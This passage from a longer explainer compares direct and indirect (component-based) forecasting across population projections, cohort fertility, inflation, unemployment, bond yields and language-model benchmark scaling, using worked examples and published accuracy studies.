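The direct route extends past totals, for example by adding the same number of people every year. The usual indirect route is the cohort-component method, which *A Bayesian cohort component projection model to estimate adult populations* (2021) credits to a 1945 paper by Leslie. It rests on an identity:

population at the end = population at the start + births − deaths + immigrants − emigrants

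The forecaster moves each age group forward, removes those expected to die, and adds net migrants and births. The table shows this calculation for an invented region of one million people, in a single 20-year step. Numbers of people are in thousands.

| Age in 20 years | Age now | Number now | Share surviving | Net migrants | Number in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Not yet born | – | – | – | 168 |
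| 20–39 | 0–19 | 200 | 0.99 | 12 | 210 |
| 40–59 | 20–39 | 250 | 0.98 | 0 | 245 |
| 60–79 | 40–59 | 300 | 0.90 | 0 | 270 |
| 80 and over | 60 and over | 250 | 0.40 | 0 | 100 |

The example assumes 0.8 children for each person aged 20–39, or about 1.6 per woman. The new total is 993,000, after 168,000 births, 187,000 deaths and a net gain of 12,000 migrants. Real projections use steps of one or five years and a separate birth rate for each age of mother.

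If the region had 950,000 people twenty years ago, a straight line through the totals gives 1,050,000. The cohort-component forecast is lower because it uses the population's age structure, which the totals don't show. The main childbearing ages now contain 250,000 people, but only 200,000 are about to enter them.

However, the cohort-component forecast also depends on migration and fertility. If 44,000 net migrants arrive instead of 12,000, and have children at the same rate, the population reaches 1,050,000, which matches the straight-line forecast. If there are 0.6 children per young adult instead of 0.8, the cohort-component forecast is 4% too high. After another 20 years at the same rates, it is 13% too high, because there are also fewer parents.

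### How long the age structure helps

The same thing happened to real American projections. *An Evaluation of Population Projections by Age* (Smith and Tayman, 2003) compared the Census Bureau's national projections with later censuses. The table shows the percentage errors in the projections published in 1972. Positive numbers mean the projection was too high.

| Age group | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
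|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 22.4 | 18.9 | 11.1 |
| 5–14 | 0.7 | 22.0 | 8.5 |
| 15–24 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 10.9 |
| 25–34 | −1.8 | −3.6 | −8.8 |
| 35–44 | −1.9 | −2.5 | −8.1 |
| 45–54 | −1.5 | −2.3 | −4.9 |
| 55–64 | −3.1 | −3.5 | −7.0 |
| 65 and over | −6.4 | −11.1 | −17.3 |
| Total population | −0.6 | 1.1 | −2.4 |

In 1980 the projection was close for people between 5 and 64, nearly all of whom were alive when the bureau made it. The large error was among young children, and it moved to ages 5–14 by 1990 and 15–24 by 2000. Nearly everyone aged 25–44 in 2000 was born before the projection, so births can't explain the shortfall at those ages. The likely cause is higher immigration than the bureau assumed.

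The total was much more accurate than the figures for individual age groups because the bureau projected too many young people and too few old ones, and it was partly luck that these errors offset each other. In the projections published in 1962, the error for children under 5 reached 84% by 1980, the errors at other ages did little to offset it, and the total was 10.9% too high.

In the five sets of national projections that Smith and Tayman examined, the error in total population averaged 1.6% after about ten years and 4.8% after about twenty. Knowing the age structure probably helps most nationally, where migration is a smaller part of growth. For states and counties, migration is often the main cause of growth and the hardest component to predict. Almost 90% of Florida's growth in recent decades came from net migration, and the ages of current residents are little help in predicting who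 will move there.

### Tests against extrapolating the total

Smith and Sincich (1992), in *Evaluating the forecast accuracy and bias of alternative population projections for states*, compared eight methods of forecasting the populations of American states. The forecasts started at five dates between 1955 and the early 1980s. For the cohort-component method, they used the Census Bureau's published state projections. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error for five of the methods.

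| Method | Route | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Direct | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Constant percentage growth | Direct | 3.9 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| ARIMA | Direct | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Constant share of national growth | Direct | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| Cohort-component | Indirect | 3.7 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |

The straight line and the cohort-component method were almost equally accurate up to 15 years ahead. At 20 years, the straight line's average error was 1.1 percentage points lower, but that average includes forecasts made in 1955, when the Census Bureau did not project that far. For forecasts made in 1970 alone, the error was 11.5% for the straight line and 12.8% for the cohort-component method. Which method was more accurate also depended on the starting date. For forecasts made in 1955, all four of the bureau's series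 were more accurate than the straight line at 15 years.

For nearly every combination of starting and target year, Smith and Sincich found no statistically significant difference between the methods. In the two exceptions, one of the bureau's series had a significantly larger error than a simpler method. As in the life expectancy tests, the version of a method mattered more than whether it was direct or indirect. At 20 years, the difference in error between two direct methods, the straight line and constant percentage growth, was more than four times the difference between the straight line and the indirect cohort-component method.

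Smith and Sincich argue that birth, death and migration rates are as hard to forecast as total population, which cancels the benefit of knowing the age structure. The bureau's alternative series offer some support for this. The four that started in 1964 combined different assumptions about fertility, mortality and migration, yet their 15-year errors were all between 8.4% and 9.7%. Changing the assumptions changed the errors for individual states but did not reduce the average much.

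The one contrary result comes from a 1981 study by Keyfitz, which found that constant percentage growth predicted national population less accurately than professional demographers' projections did. Smith and Sincich point out that the study tested only that simple method, from a single starting year, with growth rates measured over only five years. Constant percentage growth was also the worst method in their own test, so Keyfitz's result provides little evidence about the accuracy of straight-line projections.

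More recent work on small areas mostly agrees with the state results. Wilson, Grossman and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for small area population forecasts*, reviewed 84 publications from 2001 to 2020 and concluded that simple extrapolation is often at least as accurate as more complex methods. In one test they describe, for local areas in New South Wales, scaling cohort-component forecasts to match totals from simple extrapolation made them much more accurate, which suggests that the extrapolated totals were closer to the truth.

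Indirect forecasts are at a particular disadvantage in small areas. Rees and Wilson (2023) explain that these areas have too few births, deaths and moves to give reliable rates. A single large family moving house can change a village's migration rate at several ages.

The Hamilton–Perry method is a simplified cohort method that needs only two censuses and does not require a forecaster to estimate those rates. If a county had 1,000 people aged 20–24 at one census and 1,100 aged 30–34 ten years later, the method multiplies the next group of 20–24-year-olds by 1.1 to forecast their number ten years on. The ratio combines deaths and migration. Smith and Tayman scaled such forecasts to extrapolated totals and compared them with full cohort-component projections. For states, the average error across age groups twenty years ahead was 10.7% with Hamilton–Perry and 12.6% with the full method. For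 Florida counties, it was 15.4% with Hamilton–Perry and 15.2% with the full method.

But detailed migration data can still improve accuracy. For Australian local areas, Wilson (2022) obtained more accurate forecasts from a model with estimated migration flows than from two versions of the Hamilton–Perry method.

More elaborate direct methods have not clearly improved on simple ones either. Wilson, Grossman and Temple (2023), in *Evaluation of the best M4 competition methods for small area population forecasting*, applied the ten most accurate methods from an international forecasting competition, including neural networks, to the total populations of about 4,100 small areas. One of their two benchmarks extended growing populations along a straight line and shrinking ones at a constant percentage rate. The other averaged two forecasts, one based on each area's share of the national population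 and the other on its share of national growth.

Ten years ahead, the median errors in Australia were 7.3% and 7.1% for the benchmarks and between 6.3% and 7.7% for the competition methods. In New Zealand they were 8.4% and 6.5% for the benchmarks and between 7.0% and 9.9% for the competition methods. One competition method forecast that a New Zealand suburb would have more than 1 million people within five years, and another forecast more than 43 million for the same suburb. Any planner would notice such errors, but they show what can happen when a model of total population doesn't include births, deaths or houses to limit growth.

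Most of these tests cover horizons of 5 to 20 years. Rayer (2008) tested forecasts up to 30 years ahead for 2,482 American counties, but the results that Wilson, Grossman and colleagues report from his study only compare simple extrapolations with one another. The methods differed little in accuracy at 10 and 20 years, but by 30 years constant percentage growth had by far the largest errors. The population tests therefore support direct forecasting at about the horizons where it also did reasonably well for life expectancy, but they do not show how well it does at 50 years.

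Planners need population forecasts by age to decide how many schools or care homes to build. *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* concludes that the cohort-component method is hard to improve on when age composition matters, but that the evidence is mixed when only the total matters.

### Fertility as a plain sum

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she experienced one year's birth rates at every age. It is the sum of those rates, so straight-line forecasts agree whether they are direct or indirect. Any difference between direct and indirect forecasts must therefore come from the models.

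The choice of scale is enough to produce one. In this invented example, women are having fewer children before 30 and more afterwards.

| | Children before 30 | Children from 30 | Sum of the two | Total extended directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years ago | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Now | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| In 40 years, straight lines | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| In 40 years, constant percentage changes | 0.51 | 1.42 | 1.93 | 1.52 |

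Linear extrapolation gives a forecast of 1.5 children by both the direct and indirect methods. Extrapolating constant percentage changes hardly alters the direct forecast, but it turns the slow decline in the indirect forecast into a rise, because the growing component comes to dominate the sum. This can easily happen in practice, since forecasters often model the logs of rates to keep the rates above zero.

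### Twenty ways to complete a cohort's fertility

The largest comparison of fertility forecasts concerns completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives. Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä (2018), in *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility*, tested 162 variants of 20 methods on 1,096 birth cohorts in 29 countries, then repeated the test on UN data for 201 countries.

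Each method forecast the births a cohort would still have by age 40, using that cohort's data only up to some age between 20 and 39. The benchmark, called "freeze rates", keeps the birth rate at each age at its latest observed level. Only four methods consistently beat it. Two are simple extrapolations, by Myrskylä and colleagues and by de Beer. The other two, by Schmertmann and colleagues and by Ševčíková and colleagues, are Bayesian methods that also use data from other countries.

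The table also includes the Hyndman–Ullah method and a fertility model by Ronald Lee, both related to the mortality models described earlier. Errors are percentages of actual completed fertility.

| Method | Median error | 90% of errors are below | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myrskylä and colleagues | 0.8 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Schmertmann and colleagues | 0.9 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| De Beer | 1.0 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
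| Ševčíková and colleagues | 1.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Freeze rates | 1.6 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Lee | 1.2 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 1.1 | 11.8 | 3.9 |

Lee's model and Hyndman–Ullah had smaller median errors than the benchmark, but larger mean errors because they sometimes had very large errors. The method by Myrskylä and colleagues limits that risk. According to *Projecting the Contribution of Assisted Reproductive Technology to Completed Cohort Fertility*, it extends the last five years' trend at each age for five more years and then holds the rates constant. If the birth rate at age 33 has risen from 0.09 to 0.10 in the last five years, the method raises it to 0.11 over the next five and holds it there. This captures some of the postponed births that the freeze-rates method misses, without assuming that postponement will continue for decades.

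The best method depended on how much of a cohort's childbearing remained. For women over 30, the simple extrapolations were up to 40% more accurate than freeze rates. For women under 25, when the forecast had to cover more than 15 years, they mostly had no advantage and were often worse. The method by Ševčíková and colleagues did best for these younger women and lost most of its advantage for women over 35.

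These comparisons test the value of complexity more than that of direct forecasting. Freeze rates and the simple extrapolations both work on birth rates by age, so they are indirect, and the study did not include a simple line through the completed fertility of earlier cohorts. The closest thing to a direct method is the one in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (Ševčíková, Li and colleagues, 2015), which projects the total fertility rate and then divides it between ages. Its success with younger women is weak evidence for starting from the aggregate at longer horizons, since the advantage may come from its use of data from other countries.

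The clearest difference from life expectancy is that a forecast of no change is harder to beat for fertility. Mortality has been falling for so long that assuming no change works poorly. In Shang's ten-year test, leaving the drift out of a random walk more than doubled the error for women's life expectancy. Birth rates have both risen and fallen, so extending their recent trend too far can easily produce a larger error than assuming no change.

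None of the 20 methods forecast fertility well when it changed suddenly. Even the best had large errors for eastern Germany, where fertility collapsed after reunification, and for Algeria, where it fell from over eight children per woman to about two between the 1970s and the 2000s. Bohk-Ewald and colleagues caution that their results do not extend to long-term forecasts, for which the data series are too short.

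## Economics, finance and machine learning

Prices and unemployment figures come out every month, so economists can test far more forecasts than demographers can. But none of the economic and financial tests described here goes beyond 18 months, so they can't show whether direct or indirect forecasts are more accurate at fifty years. They can help show whether the results for life expectancy and population apply only to those subjects.

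### Inflation in the euro area

The euro area's main consumer price index is a weighted average of the prices of many goods and services. A forecaster can forecast the index directly, or forecast five parts of it (unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services) and combine the forecasts, weighting each part by its share of consumer spending. Hubrich (2005) compared the two methods in *Forecasting euro area inflation* and concluded that combining component forecasts does not necessarily help predict annual inflation 12 months ahead.

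Hendry and Hubrich (2006) extended this comparison. They fitted each model to monthly data from January 1992 to January 1998, then added one month at a time until December 2000, which gave 36 forecasts at each horizon. The table shows the RMSE of the annual inflation forecasts, in percentage points. A lag is a past value that the model uses as a predictor.

| Model | Route | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
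|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each series from its own past, strict rule for adding lags | Direct | 0.137 | 0.431 | 0.740 |
| The same | Indirect | 0.139 | 0.478 | 0.880 |
| Each series from its own past, looser rule | Direct | 0.139 | 0.404 | 0.921 |
| The same | Indirect | 0.141 | 0.478 | 0.904 |
| Random walk with drift for every price index | Direct | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.766 |
| The same | Indirect | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.771 |
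| Joint model of the five components | Indirect | 0.151 | 0.670 | 1.402 |

With the strict rule for choosing lags, the indirect forecast's error was 1% larger than the direct forecast's at one month and 19% larger at 12 months. With the looser rule, the indirect forecast was slightly more accurate at 12 months, so the direct forecast's apparent advantage at the longest horizon depends on the rule.

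The random walks had almost the same error whether they forecast the index directly or indirectly, as expected from the algebra for fixed weights. The errors differ slightly because the weights in the index change every year and the models use logarithms of prices.

The joint model of the components had by far the largest error. It has at least 55 coefficients, and the earliest forecasts used only about six years of monthly data. The difference in error between this model and the best indirect forecast at 12 months is more than four times the difference between the two routes under the strict rule.

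These 36 forecasts are weaker evidence than 36 independent forecasts would be. The 12-month forecasts cover only three years and overlap heavily, so one unexpected event affects many of them. Hendry and Hubrich did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, because such tests are unreliable in samples this small.

In *To aggregate or not to aggregate*, a European Central Bank study, Benalal, Diaz del Hoyo and colleagues (2004) found that direct forecasts of the overall price index were clearly better than indirect ones at 12 and 18 months, while results at shorter horizons were mixed. For the index without unprocessed food and energy, however, the indirect forecast was more accurate. Those two components may explain why indirect forecasts of the overall index do worse, since bad weather and oil prices can move them suddenly and an indirect forecaster has to predict each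 separately. Adding up forecasts for the four largest countries did not seem to improve accuracy either.

Changing weights create another difficulty. In the euro-area data, energy's weight fell by 6.5% in 1999, then rose by 3.4% and 5.6% in the next two years. Cobb (2017), in *Aggregate Density Forecasting from Disaggregate Components Using Large VARs*, notes that forecasting more than one period ahead usually requires forecasting the weights too, and that holding them fixed does the most harm at long horizons.

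Over a single year, though, this error is probably small. If energy has a weight of 10% and its price rises by 20%, it adds 2 percentage points to inflation. If the true weight is 9.4%, energy adds 1.88 points. The difference of 0.12 points is much smaller than the typical 12-month errors in the table.

### Inflation in the United States and later tests

Hendry and Hubrich (2011) tested their method, which adds past component prices to a model of total inflation, on American data from before and after 1984. That year is a common dividing line between the volatile inflation of the 1970s and the calmer period that followed. Their results supported using sector price data in both periods.

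Their earlier paper shows how much the benefit can depend on the starting year. The table gives the RMSE of 12-month forecasts for 1998–2004, in percentage points, calculated from the published ratios. A factor here is a series that summarises the movements of several component prices.

| Information in the model of US inflation | Data from 1990 | Data from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Past inflation only | 0.781 | 0.978 |
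| Past inflation and energy prices | 0.796 | 0.867 |
| Past inflation and one factor | 0.790 | 0.868 |
| Past inflation and two factors, with extra lags | 0.905 | 0.748 |

Including component prices made forecasts of total inflation worse when the data started in 1990, but cut the error by up to 24% when the data started in 1980. Hendry and Hubrich think the longer history helped because prices varied more in the 1980s, which made the links between the components and total inflation easier to estimate.

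But much of the improvement only made up for lost accuracy, since the model with past inflation alone did worse when its data included the 1980s. The best model with component prices, fitted to the long history, had an error only 4% below that of the simplest model fitted to the short history. It was the best of eleven such models, and a forecaster in 1998 could not have known which one to pick.

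Lütkepohl found similarly modest gains for euro-area inflation in 2005–2008, using joint models of total inflation and some of its components. One month ahead, the best joint model had an error 7.7% below that of a simple model of total inflation. A model of total inflation alone did equally well after he removed its least useful lags. At 12 months, the best model added only French inflation and reduced the error by 6%, while one with four groups of prices increased it by 21%.

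Other studies favour the indirect route. Bermingham and D'Agostino used price data from the United States and the euro area and found that adding up component forecasts can significantly improve accuracy, according to Central Banking's *ECB paper identifies benefits of forecast aggregation*. Fulton and Hubrich reached a similar conclusion about American inflation, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. But they still found simple models hard to beat, according to Central Banking's *Fed paper finds ways to boost forecast performance*.

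Chalmovianský (2020) compared direct forecasts with sums of component forecasts for the euro area and five of its member countries. The central forecasts from the two methods were about equally accurate. Both methods used the same set of predictors, so differences in outside information could not explain this result. After the financial crisis, their relative accuracy generally changed only temporarily.

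The direct route tended to give better density forecasts, which assign a probability to every possible rate of inflation. Building a density forecast for the total from its components requires an estimate of how the components' errors are related. Suppose five equally weighted components each have a typical error of 1 point, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.3. The typical error of their average is 0.66 points. Assuming that the errors are independent gives 0.45 points, which makes the prediction interval a third too narrow.

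A good joint model can avoid this problem. Cobb forecast consumer prices and GDP in France, Germany and the United Kingdom one quarter ahead, with 12 components for each total. His joint models produced density forecasts about as accurate as those from simple models of the total, or more accurate. He did not test longer horizons, where the weights would also have been uncertain.

### Unemployment

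Lütkepohl also used joint models to forecast the euro area's unemployment rate for 2005–2008, with monthly data from 1995 onward. The table shows the RMSE of these models divided by the RMSE of a model of the euro-area rate alone.

| National rates added to the model | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Germany, France and Spain | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
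| Germany, France, Spain and Italy | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| One factor from ten countries | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Two factors from ten countries | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.33 |

The best models beat the benchmark by more as the horizon grew. With Germany, France and Spain, the error was 7% lower at one month and 42% lower at 12 months. In theory, component data should eventually stop helping if the unemployment rate tends to return to a fixed level, but that may take more than a year.

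Adding Italy removed almost all of the gain. With six lags, the most Lütkepohl allowed, a model with the euro-area rate and four national rates has 155 coefficients, compared with 100 for one with three national rates. The results therefore support using a few well-chosen components, but the countries are much easier to choose in hindsight. The 12-month figures also come from only 37 overlapping forecasts.

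Another way to use components is to forecast the flows of people into and out of unemployment. Let u be the unemployment rate, s the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find work. Ignoring people who enter or leave the workforce, next month's rate is

u + s(1 − u) − fu

If s and f stay constant, the unemployment rate moves towards s / (s + f), and the remaining gap shrinks by a fraction s + f each month. The table compares two invented labour markets. In the fast one, s rises from 2% to 3% a month while f stays at 30%. In the slow one, these rates are all a quarter as large. Unemployment starts at 6.25% in both markets and moves towards 9.1%.

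| Months after the rise in s | Unemployment, fast labour market | Unemployment, slow labour market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| 12 | 9.1% | 8.1% |

At month 0, the flows indicate a coming rise in the unemployment rate, but the rate itself does not. A direct forecast of the rate from a random walk without drift would stay at 6.3%.

*The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment* (Barnichon and Nekarda, 2012) forecasts the US unemployment rate from flows of workers into and out of unemployment. In the near term, the model's RMSE was about 30% below that of the next-best forecast, among a survey of professional forecasters, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts and basic time-series models. The model did especially well around large recessions and turning points, when the history of the unemployment rate is least useful. At the shortest horizon,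 combining it with the professional survey improved on the survey alone by about 35%, according to Barnichon and Nekarda (2013).

This is one of the clearest successes for component data in any field, but it does not isolate the effect of forecasting indirectly. The flow data contain information that is missing from the unemployment rate, and a forecaster could also have added them to a direct model.

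The gain sometimes extends beyond short horizons. Barnichon and Garda's *Forecasting Unemployment Across Countries* applied the same approach to a group of OECD countries and found that it beat professional forecasts in all of them. In European countries, the improvement was especially large one year ahead, probably because Europeans generally move into and out of unemployment more slowly than Americans do. In the slow labour market in the table, unemployment rises by another 1.2 percentage points between the third month and the twelfth, so today's flows still help to predict next year's rate.

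### Bond yields

A bond's yield is the annual return an investor earns by buying the bond now and holding it until it matures. In *Yield Curve Prediction with Machine Learning*, Tan Kang (2026) compared two ways of forecasting US government bond yields. The "direct-yield" approach fits a separate model for each maturity. The factor-based approach summarises the yields at all maturities with a few numbers, forecasts those numbers, and rebuilds the yields from them.

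The simpler factor model uses three numbers: the level L, the slope S and the curvature C. For a bond with m months to maturity,

yield = L + S × g(m) + C × (g(m) − exp(−λm)), where g(m) = (1 − exp(−λm)) / (λm)

With λ fixed at 0.0609, g is 0.91 for a three-month bond and 0.14 for a ten-year bond, so a one-percentage-point rise in S raises the three-month yield by 0.91 points and the ten-year yield by 0.14.

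Investors set bond yields in a market, and the forecaster then estimates the three factors from those yields. The factors are more like the Lee–Carter index than like components in the sense used for life expectancy, so the comparison only partly parallels the choice between the direct and indirect routes.

The closest match is forecasting the difference between two yields. A forecaster can model the difference directly or calculate it from a forecast of the whole set of yields. The next table shows the errors of both kinds of forecast for 2015–2025, as RMSEs in percentage points. The forecasts use only past yields. A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and an autoregression predicts a series from its own past values.

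| Forecast | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year yield: no change | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Ten-year yield: direct, random forest | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| Ten-year yield: three factors, random forest | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| Ten-year yield: three factors, autoregression | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Ten-year minus two-year yield: no change | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
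| Ten-year minus two-year yield: direct, random forest | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Ten-year minus two-year yield: three factors, random forest | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Ten-year minus two-year yield: three factors, autoregression | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

The direct approach did best at short horizons, especially for the difference between yields, but its advantage over the factor-based approach shrank as the horizon grew. For that difference, the factor model with random forests had an error 87% larger than the direct model's at one month and 8% larger at 12 months.

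Part of the reason is probably that the forecast starts with an error, as in the original Lee–Carter method. The three-factor formula misses today's yields by 0.114 percentage points on average. If that error is independent of the others, it raises a typical one-month error from 0.25 points to 0.27 but barely changes a 12-month error of 1 point.

The gains at long horizons also depend on the type of model. At 12 months, the three-factor autoregression was more accurate than the direct random forest at all ten maturities. When both approaches used random forests, the three-factor model was more accurate at only four maturities and tied at one. Much of the factors' advantage at 12 months therefore seems to come from using a simpler forecasting model. A forecast of no change was more accurate than either random forest at every maturity.

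A model that fits current yields more closely can forecast future yields less accurately. Tan Kang also tried a more flexible factor model, whose shape parameters could change every month. This cut the average error in fitting the yields from 0.092 to 0.028 percentage points. With random forests, however, it raised the error of one-month forecasts of the three-month yield from 0.17 to 0.40.

Earlier studies of bond yields disagree about the role of the horizon. According to Tan Kang, Rahimi (2020) found that direct forecasts were competitive for short maturities, while factor models did better at longer maturities and horizons. De Pooter and colleagues (2010) found that factor models did poorly at every horizon from one month to a year.

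### Language-model benchmarks

Developers of language models often want to predict how well a large model will do on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, before they pay to train it. They can fit a curve to the scores of smaller models and extend it. The horizon is then measured in compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, rather than in years. Forecasting the score of a model with ten times the compute of the largest one in the data is harder than forecasting the score of one with twice as much.

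A direct fit relates a model's benchmark accuracy to compute. A two-stage forecast first predicts the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, and then uses a second curve to convert loss into accuracy. Like the bond factors, loss is a measurement related to the benchmark score but not a component of it. The components would be the results on individual questions.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compares direct and two-stage forecasts. The researchers fitted both kinds of curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested them on models trained with more. The direct fits consistently gave better predictions, even though the two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models more closely.

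The researchers attribute this to compounding errors, since the second stage can magnify a small error from the first. Suppose accuracy depends on loss in this invented way:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (2.1 − loss)))

A forecaster predicts that a model will have a loss of 2.00, but the trained model has a loss of 2.04. The predicted loss is only 2% too low, but the model's predicted accuracy is 73% and its actual accuracy is 65%. The whole error of 8 percentage points comes from the first stage, which predicts the loss, because the second-stage curve that converts loss to accuracy is exactly right.

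Using two stages does not by itself make a forecast worse. If a forecaster draws straight lines through the same two models at both stages, the result is the same as a straight line drawn directly from compute to accuracy. The methods differ when the curves have different shapes or do not pass exactly through the data. The direct fits in this test may therefore have been more accurate partly because their curves suited the larger models better.

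In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 language models. The one-step methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. The two-step methods first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict benchmark scores. This measure was either a summary of scores on several benchmarks or an Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer one model's answers to another's.

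The main forecasts use a two-step method that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from its Elo rating. They cover how well models would perform at software development, cybersecurity and research engineering by the beginning of 2026.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they use very different intermediate measures. An Elo rating combines many human judgements, so it may be a steadier measure of a model's general ability than its score on one benchmark. Forecasters use record life expectancy in a similar way. Loss may add less information if it follows compute closely.

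### What recurs across the fields

In most of these tests, as with life expectancy and population, the version of a method mattered at least as much as whether it was direct or indirect. At 12 months, the errors of the indirect inflation forecasts ranged from 0.77 to 1.40 percentage points, while the errors of the best direct and indirect forecasts differed by only 0.03 points. For unemployment, adding one country to a joint model could remove nearly all of its advantage. A forecaster who compares only one model of each type may easily attribute a difference in accuracy to direct or indirect forecasting when it comes from the particular models chosen.

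A close fit to past data was also a poor guide to forecast accuracy in more than one field. The flexible bond model and the two-stage benchmark curves both fitted well and forecast badly. In the Lee–Carter tests, however, starting from the latest observed death rates did improve forecasts. That adjustment matches the current level of the series, which is different from adding flexibility to a model of how the series changes.

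The effect of the horizon varies between studies. Direct forecasts of euro-area inflation improved relative to indirect ones as the horizon approached 12 months in some tests, while direct forecasts of bond yields became relatively worse at longer horizons. Component data improved American unemployment forecasts most clearly in the near term, but the gains in Europe were especially large a year ahead.

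Part of the explanation may be that changes in the components take longer to affect the aggregate in some fields than in others. In the fast labour market above, today's flows have almost their full effect on unemployment within 12 months, whereas a generation's smoking habits can affect death rates for half a century. Component data remain useful for longer when the changes they record affect the aggregate more slowly, so the horizon at which one type of forecast becomes more accurate than the other in economics does not necessarily apply to life expectancy.

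## Recovering age detail and using both routes together

Planners who forecast life expectancy directly usually still need death rates by age. A cohort-component population projection requires the share of each age group that will survive, and a pension fund needs to know how many of its members will be alive at 70, 80 and 90. An insurer prices an annuity, which pays a fixed sum each year until the buyer dies, by multiplying each future payment by the buyer's chance of living to receive it and discounting for interest. Shang and Haberman, in *Grouped multivariate and functional time series forecasting*, forecast Japanese death rates from age 60 upward to price annuities.

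Life expectancy at birth (e0) does not determine any of these figures. The table uses the four-group life table from the first section and shows two futures in which e0 rises from 78.3 to 82.0.

| | Now | Fastest progress among the young | Equal percentage progress at all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate, 0–19 | 0.0005 | 0.00027 | 0.00039 |
| Death rate, 20–59 | 0.002 | 0.00128 | 0.00154 |
| Death rate, 60–79 | 0.02 | 0.0148 | 0.0154 |
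| Death rate, 80 and over | 0.12 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 78.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Remaining years at 60 | 22.2 | 24.6 | 25.3 |
| Remaining years at 80 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10.8 |

At 3% interest, an annuity of €1,000 a year bought at 80 should cost about €7,500 in the first future and €8,200 in the second. An insurer with a perfect forecast of e0 could still misprice it by 9%.

### Solving for the Lee–Carter index

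The United Nations uses a version of the Lee–Carter model to recover death rates from its life expectancy forecasts. The forecaster fits the model as usual but, instead of forecasting the index, finds the value that gives a life table with the e0 already forecast.

The first future in the table comes from this calculation, with the sensitivities used earlier (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) and a target of 82.0 years:

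1. Try an index of −1. The life table gives 80.8 years, which is too low.
2. Try −2. This gives 83.1 years, which is too high.
3. Try the midpoint, −1.5. This gives 82.0 years, so the search stops.
4. Read off the death rates. At 60–79, for example, the rate is 0.02 × exp(0.2 × −1.5) = 0.0148.

The solution is unique because e0 always rises as the index falls. But it depends on the sensitivities, and if they are equal, the same search gives the second future in the table.

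*Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* describes three additions in the UN's version. The UN estimates women's and men's patterns together so that they do not drift apart, fills in death rates at the oldest ages with a standard curve, and "rotates" the sensitivities, gradually moving improvement from younger to older ages as life expectancy rises. In the example, rotation would move the result from the first future towards the second. The forecaster has to choose how fast to rotate, since the speed can't be determined from e0.

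### The Linear Link model

Pascariu, Basellini and colleagues (2020), in *The linear link*, start from the same problem. They see many advantages in forecasting life expectancy directly, but accept that rebuilding an accurate life table from that forecast is not straightforward. Their model uses the high correlation between life expectancy and the death rate at each age to link the rates to e0, without forecasting an index over time. It builds on demographers' methods for countries with poor data.

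As a simplified example of such a link, suppose the death rate at 60–79 was 0.030 when life expectancy was 72 and is 0.020 now that it is 78.3. A straight line relating the log of the death rate to the log of life expectancy has a slope of −4.8, so each 1% rise in life expectancy goes with a fall of about 4.8% in the death rate. A forecast of 82 years is 4.7% above the present level, which puts the death rate at 0.016. The forecaster repeats this for every age, calculates a life table, and adjusts the rates until they give a life expectancy of exactly 82.

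A high correlation is limited evidence for a fixed link between life expectancy and age-specific death rates. Life expectancy has risen and most death rates have fallen for decades, so the two would be highly correlated even if the ages contributing most to the gains had changed. If future gains come from older ages than past gains did, a fixed link will assign too much of the improvement to young ages, as fixed Lee–Carter sensitivities do.

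### How much the reconstruction loses

Clark also tested a reconstruction like the UN's in the study that compared e0 forecasts. He forecast e0 with the Bayesian model and then solved for the Lee–Carter index. He compared the resulting death rates with those from his flow-field method, which forecasts the whole age pattern, across about 1.66 million combinations of country, year, sex and age.

The mean absolute error in log death rates was 1.143 for the reconstruction and 0.424 for the flow field. A log error of 1.143 means a death rate about 3.1 times too high or too low, and an error of 0.424 means a factor of 1.5. Both averages weight each age by the share of people who survive to it.

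| Age | Flow field | Reconstruction from e0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.520 | 2.542 |
| 1–14 | 0.679 | 2.276 |
| 15–29 | 0.513 | 1.168 |
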